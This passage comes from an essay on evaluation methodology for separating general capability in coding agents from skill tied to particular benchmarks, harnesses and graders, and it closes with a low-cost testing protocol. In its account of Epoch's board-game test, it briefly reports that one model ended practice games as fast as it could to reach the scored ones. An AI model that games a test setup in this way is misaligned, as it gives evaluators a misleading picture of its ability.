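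The result therefore depends on how the developer defines the families, and subject matter can be a poor guide to transfer. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained agents in one of four environments and tested them in the other three. Training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, transferred better to a simulated science laboratory than training on household chores, although the chores look much more like laboratory work. A developer who fixes the list of families beforehand and omits each in turn cannot choose the omission that gives the most flattering result.

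A model that fails every task in the omitted family is also a problem, because its score can't fall and small gains may not show. Liu, Guan and colleagues started with a model that scored near zero in two of their environments, so they first gave it some practice in both. This made the experiment possible, but the model was then already familiar with those environments. Adding easier tasks to the omitted family's test would avoid the need for such practice.

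The omitted family of tasks also has to be absent from all of the model's earlier RL training. Surge AI improved a Qwen model's score on SWE-Bench Pro by training it on office tasks that included no coding, but Alibaba Cloud had already trained that model on a great many RL environments, surely including code. The experiment therefore shows that office tasks can help a model that already has RL training in programming. It doesn't show that they would help a model without it.

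### What a random split misses

Developers more often hold out a random share of one environment's tasks. As Surge AI noted about its own held-out set, these tasks use the same tools, templates and grader as the training tasks. SWE-smith, for example, has about 390 tasks from each project, so a model tested on a random tenth and trained on the rest will have practised on about 350 tasks from each project in the test. Anything it has learned about a project's layout, the style of the artificial bugs or a weakness in the grader will help it on the test.

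A model can improve on held-out harder tasks by learning skills specific to one environment. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, training on only the easier WebShop tasks raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the harder ones from 17.4% to 77.5%, but training on all the WebShop tasks raised its scores in the other four environments by an average of only 4.8 points.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, propose a way to measure how much a split really tests. They train one copy of a model on a benchmark's training split and another, which they call the oracle, on the test questions themselves. They then give both copies the test:

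Oracle Performance Gap = (oracle's score − other copy's score) ÷ oracle's score

The gap is a percentage of the oracle's score, so if the oracle scores 80% and the other copy 60%, the gap is 25%. Chen and colleagues tested models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems and one of healthcare questions. The gap was between −0.8% and 1.1% after RL, so practising on the exact test questions gave almost no advantage. It was between 4.7% and 36.0% after imitation.

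They conclude that a good score on unseen questions no longer shows that an RL-trained model generalises. But a gap near zero has more than one explanation. The 7-billion-parameter model's healthcare score rose from 52.2% to 75.2% with ordinary training and to 75.6% with training on the test, so it had evidently learned something that applied to the whole benchmark. On MATH, the smaller model's score rose only from 62.2% to 64.6%, even when it trained on the test questions. It would have scored close to 100% if it had memorised the answers, so the gap there is small mainly because neither copy learned much.

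The gap also can't show how far a skill extends beyond the benchmark. To measure this, Chen and colleagues trained models on 2,000 problems with similar wording and subject matter, then tested them on five groups of problems, each less similar to the training set than the last. The larger model gained 7.25 points on the most similar group, then 6.5, 5.0 and 1.25, and lost 2.5 on the least similar. The smaller model went from a gain of 2.25 to a loss of 3.75. Each group had only 80 problems, so the individual figures are rough, but both models' gains shrank steadily as the problems became less similar.

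Chen and colleagues did not test code generation. A developer could test it by training one throwaway copy of a model on SWE-bench tasks and another on bug fixes from other projects.

### Test tasks at increasing distance

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, control the distance more precisely by building test tasks from each training task. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 64 programming-contest problems and tested it at five levels:

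- D0 is the training problem itself, solved in Python.
- D1 is the same problem, solved in C++.
- D2 is the same computation with a new story around it.
- D3 is a different problem that needs the same type of algorithm.
- D4 is a recent contest problem with no intended connection to the training problem.

Longer training usually increases both memorisation and transfer, so comparing two finished models would not separate the two effects. Zhang and colleagues instead compare checkpoints that solve the training problems equally often, which they call matched memorisation. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded at one level of matched memorisation.

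| Model | D0 | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26 | 24 | 29 | 24 | 22 |
| After imitation | 61 | 41 | 31 | 19 | 22 |
| After RL | 60 | 54 | 38 | 33 | 35 |

The imitation-trained and RL-trained copies look identical on the training problems. The imitation copy lost nearly all of its gain when the problems were given a new story, while the RL copy kept some of its gain at every level. Part of the difference comes from Python habits. On average, 17.6% of the imitation copy's C++ programs failed to compile, against 5.5% of the RL copy's.

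The results at D3 and D4 are less certain because each level has only 64 problems. When Zhang and colleagues trained on 256 problems, or used a different 8-billion-parameter model, RL kept its lead on the near levels, but all methods performed similarly on the far ones.

They also tried giving each training problem a hint that named its key idea. With these hints, RL reached the same training score after 60 steps instead of 170, but the model did worse at D3 and D4, so a developer who watched only the training score would have chosen the hints.

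A developer could build a similar series for repository repair. The test closest to training might present a bug from the training set in another harness, the next might move the bug to a different project with a new report, and the farthest might ask for a new feature. The gain from training would shrink slowly along the series if the model had become more capable in general, but would mostly disappear after the first test or two if it had mainly acquired a trained-in skill.

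### Crossing task, harness and grader

A series of experiments that changes several things one after another can't show how much each change matters. A crossed design tests every combination of those changes. Suppose a developer trains one copy of a model on bug repair in a single harness, with software tests as the grader, and keeps a matched copy without that training. It then tests both copies on bug repair and on new features, in the training harness and in an unfamiliar one. It scores all the work with tests and with reviews by maintainers who don't know which copy wrote it.

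The numbers below are invented. Each is the trained copy's lead over the matched copy, in percentage points, under one of three possible outcomes.

| Task | Harness | Grader | General capability | Trained-in skill | Harness skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug repair | Training | Tests | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Bug repair | Training | Maintainers | 17 | 11 | 18 |
| Bug repair | New | Tests | 18 | 9 | 4 |
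| Bug repair | New | Maintainers | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| New features | Training | Tests | 15 | 7 | 16 |
| New features | Training | Maintainers | 13 | 3 | 14 |
| New features | New | Tests | 14 | 2 | 3 |
| New features | New | Maintainers | 12 | −1 | 2 |

All three outcomes give the same 20-point gain on the familiar test. If the gain is general capability, 12 points remain when the task, harness and grader all change. If it is trained-in skill, each change removes a large part of the gain, and nothing remains after all three changes.

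The last column shows why the harness has to be varied separately from the kind of work. The gain averages 17 points in the training harness and 3 in the new one, so the model has mostly learned to operate its harness. A developer that tested new kinds of work only in its own harness would still see 16 of the 20 points of gain and might wrongly conclude that the model had become a better programmer.

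Real results would be a mixture, and the matched copy's own score would vary from row to row, so comparing scores in log-odds would be fairer than comparing them in points. Training another copy directly on the unfamiliar combination would also show how much gain is possible there.

Changing the grader is the easiest part, since the developer can score the same attempts twice. *SWIM* (2026) did this with a model that imitates students' essays at different levels of ability. An automatic essay scorer provided the model's reward during RL, so the model might have learned to do well only with that scorer. *SWIM* therefore rescored the essays with two scorers that were not used in the RL. With one of them, the RL model scored 0.647 on a scale of agreement and an imitation-trained model scored 0.501, a lead similar to the one under the original scorer. Independent scorers can still make the same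 mistakes, especially if they learned from similar essays, and so can two sets of software tests by the same author.

The experiment by Le and colleagues covers one part of this design. It uses matched checkpoints and an unseen harness, but only one kind of task and grader. Such comparisons can easily go wrong. At first, shared containers let file edits from one experimental condition appear in another's evaluation, which the team fixed before analysing the results. The team also chose its six main comparisons in the unseen harness before producing the checkpoints, so it couldn't pick the most favourable ones afterwards.

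### How many tasks the test needs

Small differences between two checkpoints are hard to tell from luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks. If each checkpoint attempts its own separate set of tasks once, it comes to

tasks per checkpoint = 7.85 × (variance of A's results + variance of B's results) ÷ difference²

At a 50% baseline pass rate, detecting a 5-point difference between two checkpoints takes about 1,570 tasks per checkpoint, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9,800. With the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the smallest difference this method would reliably detect is about 9 points. These figures assume an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The 5-point figure is 7.85 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05², where 7.85 is about (1.96 + 0.84)² and 0.5 is the sum of the two checkpoints'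 variances. Each variance is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, or 0.25 at the 50% baseline.

A paired comparison needs fewer tasks. Both checkpoints attempt the same tasks, and the analysis uses the difference on each one, so tasks that are easy or hard for both add no noise. Most of the remaining noise is random variation between attempts at the same task, which repeated attempts average out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that this variation is typically a larger source of noise than the choice of questions, and that removing it can make it possible to detect differences several times smaller.

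The table uses Miller's formula and assumes that the tasks' pass rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. It also assumes that the two checkpoints' pass rates have a correlation of 0.9 across tasks, which is plausible for copies of one model.

| Design | Tasks to detect 5 points | Tasks to detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks, one attempt | 1,570 per checkpoint | 9,800 per checkpoint |
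| Same tasks, one attempt each | 1,100 | 6,900 |
| Same tasks, four attempts each | 310 | 2,000 |
| Same tasks, eight attempts each | 180 | 1,100 |

Repeated attempts reduce the number of tasks needed, but not the computing. If each checkpoint attempts 310 tasks four times, the total is about 2,500 attempts, slightly more than the 2,200 needed for single attempts at 1,100 tasks. Repeating attempts is usually still worthwhile, because commissioning a task costs far more than running an attempt.

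These figures assume that the tasks are independent, but tasks from the same project are not. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. Such a test would need nine times as many questions to match the precision of one with independent questions. A set of 1,570 bug fixes from ten projects therefore gives a less precise score than 1,570 from several hundred. Published comparisons often ignore such limits. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, reanalysed a public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

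Adding test tasks doesn't remove the random variation between training runs. Le and colleagues trained two versions of their model with three random seeds each, and the differences between the versions were +0.62, +0.05 and −0.20 points. A developer that omitted each of six families in turn, with three seeds each time, would need 18 training runs. It would need another six for the copy with full training and the copy with almost none. That is probably affordable for a small model but very expensive for a frontier one.

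### What developers would have to disclose

Academic groups can run these experiments on open models. For a frontier model, outsiders need the developer to run them, or at least to disclose what kinds of tasks, harnesses and graders the model was trained with, and how much.

A basic disclosure of training data can fit in one small table. *Orchard* (2026) has one for the recorded attempts used to train its coding model. It gives the source of the tasks, the model that produced the attempts, the number of successes and failures, and the harness. All but 12,213 of the 107,185 attempts came from mini-SWE-agent, so testing the model in mini-SWE-agent would use a harness it saw in training. *Orchard* also names the set of tasks reserved for RL and says the team mostly used the Python ones.

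To check that a developer had really left out a family, an auditor would need more:

- the number of tasks and attempts in each family, with the projects and programming languages they came from
- every harness and type of grader, including any models that acted as judges
- the order of training and the benchmarks that guided the choice of checkpoint
- the models whose attempts the trained model imitated, because a teacher that has practised command-line jobs can pass on the skill
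- a way to search the tasks themselves, because a family called "software engineering" may contain hundreds of command-line jobs.

Developers would have commercial reasons to object. The list would show rivals which kinds of work a company plans to sell next. Some environments are valuable because nobody else has them, so buyers pay extra for exclusive use. Contracts with suppliers, or with customers whose data went into the tasks, may forbid disclosure. Details of imitated websites or copied code could invite lawsuits. A company may also not want customers to know which kinds of work its model has never practised.

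These objections are strong against disclosing individual tasks and graders, but much weaker against disclosing broad categories. If a developer said that a model was trained on 40,000 Python bug fixes in three harnesses, rivals that buy from the same suppliers would learn little, but an outside evaluator could use the information to choose unfamiliar tests.

Confidential access could cover much of the rest, as when METR examined Anthropic's internal data, though redactions limited what METR could publish. An auditor could also randomly choose which family of environments to omit from training, write the test tasks and keep them secret until training ended. The developer would train the copies of the model, and the auditor would publish only their scores. The environments would stay private, but the auditor would still have to inspect the training records to confirm that the family was omitted.

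The developer would also have to use computing power to train copies it could not sell, since each one lacks a kind of training that customers want. Running the experiment on a smaller model with the same environments would take less computing power, but a larger model might transfer more or less of what it learns.

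## Tests that outsiders can run on a finished model

Most people who evaluate a coding agent can't retrain it and don't know what its developer trained it on, but they can change the test. Newer tasks, a different harness and another kind of work each remove one possible reason for a high score. Any of these changes may also make the test harder, so an evaluator has to run several models on both versions and check whether one model's score drops more than the others'.

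### Newly written tasks

A model can't have memorised the fix for a bug that nobody had fixed when its training ended. *SWE-rebench* (2025) therefore collects recent issues and fixes from GitHub, packages each one in a container and runs every model in the same setup. By June 2026 its leaderboard set had 860 Python tasks, sorted by month (Andriushchenko, 2026, *SWE-rebench leaderboard*). SWE-bench-Live does something similar in more languages.

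SWE-rebench's monthly batches were small and varied in difficulty. AI-Radar reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 51.7% of the 48 tasks from January 2026, and AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* reports that it solved 65.3% of the 57 from February. Four other models appear in both reports, and their scores rose by 13 to 21 points. The February tasks were evidently easier, so scores can be compared only within the same batch. The organisers have since moved to larger batches, with 110 tasks in the one for March to May, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*.

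Dates also allow a more direct check for leaked answers. Suppose one model's training data ends in March and another's in June. Tasks from April and May are new only to the first. If the second model's lead is larger on those tasks than on tasks from other months, it has probably seen some of the answers, though it may just know newer versions of the software.

Good results on new tasks don't rule out trained-in skill. The *SWE-rebench* pipeline has produced more than 21,000 tasks that its developers recommend for RL. A model could practise on thousands of these and then do well on next month's test tasks, which come from the same pipeline and have the same form.

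### Private code

SWE-Bench Pro includes 276 tasks from 18 startups' private codebases, which models are unlikely to have seen. When the benchmark came out, Scale Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public tasks and 17.8% on the private ones, and that GPT-5's score fell from 23.1% to 14.9%.

Some later comparisons between public and private scores are misleading. In September 2026, GPT-5's scores were 41.8% on the public set and 14.9% on the private set. Its public score had risen by almost 19 points since the launch, apparently because Scale had rerun it with looser limits, while its private score had not changed. The table shows the four models that Scale Labs ran in mini-SWE-agent on both sets.

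| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

All four models did worse on private code, which could mean that all had seen some public answers or that the private tasks are harder. GPT-5.4's score fell 10.9 points more than Claude Opus 4.6's. That is the largest gap between any two of the four models, and if the scores are independent, its margin of error is about 10 points either way. The gap is therefore only weak evidence that GPT-5.4 had seen more of the public code.

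Scale also holds back 858 tasks from other open-source projects. They are a better check on whether a model was tuned to the public tasks, because they come from the same kind of project, but Scale doesn't publish scores on them.

A company can build its own private test. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes SnowPR, a set of 65 tasks made from code changes its engineers had merged. In the largest search, simple rules cut one month's 13,965 changes to 4,218. A language model scored those, AI agents inspected 384 of the best candidates, and 84 passed. People reviewed every task built from those 84. The human-written changes average 262 lines, about eight times as long as SWE-bench's, and most are in Java or C++.

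With the best of four harnesses, Claude Opus 5 solved 62 of the 65 SnowPR tasks at least once in three tries. This is strong evidence against the idea that such models can only repair familiar Python projects. However, Snowflake wrote that harness, and the repository contained instructions for coding agents. As in SWE-bench, the agents also got a clear description of each task and hidden tests checked their work, so SnowPR doesn't measure how well they would do on tasks set up differently.

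A private test also becomes less private with use, because running it on a hosted model sends the tasks to the model's developer. Scale Labs therefore lists a model only if its developer has not seen the prompts before.

### The same tasks in an unfamiliar harness

Changing only the harness shows how much of a score depends on particular tools. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, ran three sizes of GPT-5.4 on the benchmark in Codex and in Terminus-2, a harness with only a command line. The largest model's score fell from 54.7% in Codex to 50.5% in Terminus-2, the medium model's from 50.7% to 38.3%, and the smallest model's from 52.1% to 37.4%.

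OpenAI may have trained these models mainly in Codex, or small models may need better tools. Running another developer's small models in both harnesses would help distinguish these explanations. If their scores dropped just as much outside Codex, Codex would be the better harness for small models in general. If their scores dropped much less, the GPT models would have learned habits that suit Codex.

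The harness also changed the ranking. GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 57.7% to 53.4% in the developers' own figures, but Opus led by 56.7% to 50.5% in Terminus-2.

Some developers may have trained their models in Terminus-2, so it is safer to write a new harness for the test, with new tool names and a new output format, like the variants that Bai and colleagues built. Such tests can be cheap. A team at the research institute imec spent about $142 on computing to run two open models on 64 SWE-Bench Pro tasks in three harnesses. Each of the six runs solved between 28 and 33 tasks, so the differences could easily be due to chance. A model that keeps its score in a new harness may still be good only at small repairs.

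### Variants and repeated tries

Changing the details of a task is a good way to expose a memorised solution. For a bug fix, an evaluator could rename the functions, reword the report and move the same fault to another part of the program. A model that recalls the original fix should do clearly worse on the variant. The changes can also make the code harder to read, so other models have to attempt both versions to show whether the variant is harder in itself.

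Repeating each attempt shows whether a model can't do a task or only fails at it sometimes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) combines repetition with small changes to the task. Its 544 prompts, which people find easy, come in families of four close variants. One prompt, for example, asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on one try, but their average score fell to 85.8% when they had to get all four prompts in a family right.

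If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are random, it will get four answers out of four right 0.97⁴, or 88.5%, of the time. The measured average is close to that, so most of the drop comes from requiring four correct answers. If the models had consistently solved some prompt families and failed others, the stricter score would have stayed near 97%. The same method could reveal memorised answers if Kelly and colleagues reported results for the original prompts and their variants separately. They chose the prompts partly because a failure would be surprising, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the results provide little evidence about coding.

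On the 48 January SWE-rebench tasks, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 solved an average of 52.9% per try and 70.8% at least once in five tries. With a 52.9% chance on every task, it would have solved about 98% at least once. Instead, it solved some tasks fairly reliably and failed 14 on all five tries.

Small mistakes matter more on long tasks. Replit, whose users build software by describing it, chooses its models partly with a test of 17 web products that agents build up over 241 feature requests. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) reports that the three best models passed up to 98% of the test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. Occasional mistakes alone could explain this gap, since products have 32 plans on average, and a model that passed each plan independently 98% of the time would finish only 52% of products without a fault. Replit keeps nine of the products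 private. If scores on the eight public ones later rise faster than scores on the private ones, developers have probably tuned their models to the public ones.

### Unfamiliar kinds of work

All of these tests can keep the kind of task the same, so a model with trained-in skill at that kind would pass them. Burnham's proposal avoids this by checking whether scores on an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark follow the general component. An evaluator could estimate each model's general capability from its other published scores, excluding benchmarks similar to the new one. If the skill is general, models with higher estimates should do better on the unusual task. If it is mostly trained in, the estimates should predict little, and scores should depend more on what each company trained.

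The models would have to be about the same age, which leaves few to test. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. A correlation of that size would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.9 with ten models and 0.5 to 0.9 with thirty.

In Epoch AI's analysis, Burnham also suspects that benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them. If so, someone looking for an unusual benchmark among the well-known ones is more likely to find one that breaks the trend. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the task before seeing any model's score.

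The harder problem is knowing which tasks are unusual in training. A task that people rarely do may be common there, because environment builders look for anything that can be graded automatically. An evaluator can check for this. A task is a poor choice if it already has a public benchmark, if vendors sell environments for it, or if a program could easily grade it. Rules invented after the model's release, such as those of a small programming language written for the test, are safer.

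*SWE Atlas*, from Scale Labs, makes a less extreme change. It uses codebases from SWE-Bench Pro but asks agents to answer questions about the code, write tests or restructure it. In October 2026, Scale Labs listed top scores of 63.2%, 67.0% and 59.1% on these tasks, while Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro. The gap may reflect harder work or stricter grading rather than trained-in skill, so progress over time is more useful evidence. The best score on codebase questions rose to 63.2% from 45.4% in an earlier version of the leaderboard. Either the models' skill carried over, or developers began to train on codebase questions.

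Shibaev and colleagues recommend testing research models on several kinds of programming work and frontier models on a much broader range. For products with one narrow purpose, they suggest studies with human users.

### Learning on the spot

A model that lacks a skill might acquire it by practising during the test. This ability to learn is close to what Chollet calls intelligence. Outsiders can measure it without knowing the training data, as long as the task is unfamiliar enough to leave room for improvement.

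Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes one such test, EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure card game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch chose it because models start out weak at it, it involves little visual reasoning, and planning matters as much as individual moves. The benchmark covers the opening part of the game, which takes a person two to four hours. Each model gets the rulebook, a card database and a map, and plays 10 or 30 times. Epoch encourages models to take notes and learn from their mistakes. Only the last 20% of playthroughs count, so a model that plays 30 times has 24 playthroughs for practice.

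GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed almost no improvement over 30 playthroughs, and stayed far below the 20 out of 21 objectives that one experienced player achieved. Mastering the game can take a person dozens of playthroughs, so the fairest comparison would be with beginners over 30 playthroughs. Epoch is still collecting human results, and guesses that a new player would start by achieving 0 to 8 objectives.

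The models did not learn to avoid damage as well as an expert does. In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to damage, and a random player loses 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1, often because they pursued objectives before dealing with nearby threats. The models also practised poorly. Players choose a deck from 32 broad types, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst, yet models used the same type for at least half of their practice. Gemini ended four of its practice games as quickly as it could to reach the ones that counted.

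Epoch then gave the models a strategy guide written with an experienced player's advice, and scores rose by 2 to 3.5 objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, though Epoch doesn't say by how much in its note on the change. So at least part of the problem is that models don't work out useful lessons for themselves.

Epoch concludes that models remain fairly limited by their training. The flat scores are good evidence that these models learned little from practice at this game, but they don't rule out another kind of general capability. A model that did well on its first try at many unfamiliar tasks would be very useful even if it never improved. Newer models started the game with higher scores than models from a year earlier, although the measurements were noisy. The test also covered only one game and used one main harness, though Epoch informally tried Claude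 Code and Codex and saw no significant gain. Developers have released stronger models since July 2026, so the result may already be out of date.

The same design would work for code. An evaluator could write 20 feature requests for a private program built on an invented framework and have an agent do them in random order while keeping notes. The agent would also do each request without notes. The average difference between the two scores would measure learning, since random ordering means later tasks aren't harder or easier on average. Giving another copy of the agent notes written by a programmer would show whether the agent is bad at writing notes or at using them.

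### What different patterns of results suggest

An evaluator can learn more from these tests together than from any one of them. In the table, a "drop" means that a model's performance falls more than that of other models of similar age under the same change.

| Pattern of results | Most likely explanation | Another explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| High score on old public tasks, drop on new or private ones of the same kind | Leaked answers, or tuning to the public tasks | The new tasks use languages or libraries the model knows less well |
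| Drop in a new harness, on the same tasks | Skill tied to the training harness | The new harness mishandles this model's output |
| Drop on variants of tasks it solved | Memorised solutions | The variants are unclear |
| Usually succeeds, but rarely four times out of four | Unreliable, with failures that could come from slips | Tests that pass or fail at random |
| Steady on new tasks, harnesses and variants, drop on other kinds of work | Trained-in skill at one kind of task | Rivals trained on the other kinds |
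| Steady on everything, no gain from practice | Broad skill, with little ability to learn on the spot | The harness loses the notes |
| Steady on everything, clear gain from practice | General capability | The "unfamiliar" work was in the training data |

The last two patterns are the hardest to establish, since a model trained on nearly everything would also have steady scores. Gains from practice at invented rules are more convincing, because the developer can't have trained the model on those exact rules.

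### A protocol an evaluator could afford

A small evaluation group or a company with many programmers could run the following on the model in question and four rivals released at about the same time.

1. Take 80 SWE-rebench tasks newer than all five models' training data, from as many projects as possible. Run each task four times in a common harness.
2. Run the same tasks four times in a harness written for the test.
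3. Write one variant of each task, and run it four times in the common harness.
4. Choose an unfamiliar kind of programming work before seeing any scores, collect 80 tasks, and run each four times.
5. Run the 20 feature requests four times with notes, in a different random order each time, and four times without.

This comes to 1,440 attempts per model. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an average cost of $1.29 per task for Claude Opus 5. At that price, the attempts would cost about $1,860 per model, or $9,300 for five models. Long feature requests will cost more, but at three times the price the total would still be below $28,000.

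It costs more to write tasks than to run them. At the prices Barber and Denain heard, the 100 new tasks in steps 4 and 5 would cost $20,000 to $200,000. A company can cut this cost by using its own past changes, as Snowflake did. An evaluator with little money should start with steps 1 and 2, which need no new tasks and cost about $830 per model.

Before running any tests, the evaluator should delete the projects' later history and block access to GitHub. CAIS did both, but warns that stronger models may find other ways to the answer, so someone should also read a sample of the transcripts. By Miller's formula, 80 tasks with four attempts each are enough to reliably detect a gap of about 10 points between two models. Comparing how much two models' scores drop is noisier, and the smallest detectable difference would be about 14 points. Step 5 has only 20 tasks, so it would miss differences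 much smaller than 20 points. The protocol can identify a model whose skill is mostly tied to its benchmark, but it can't rank models with similar scores.

The evaluator should publish the results for all five models, including the tests on which nothing changed. They should also write new tasks for steps 4 and 5 each time, because the developers will have received the old ones.
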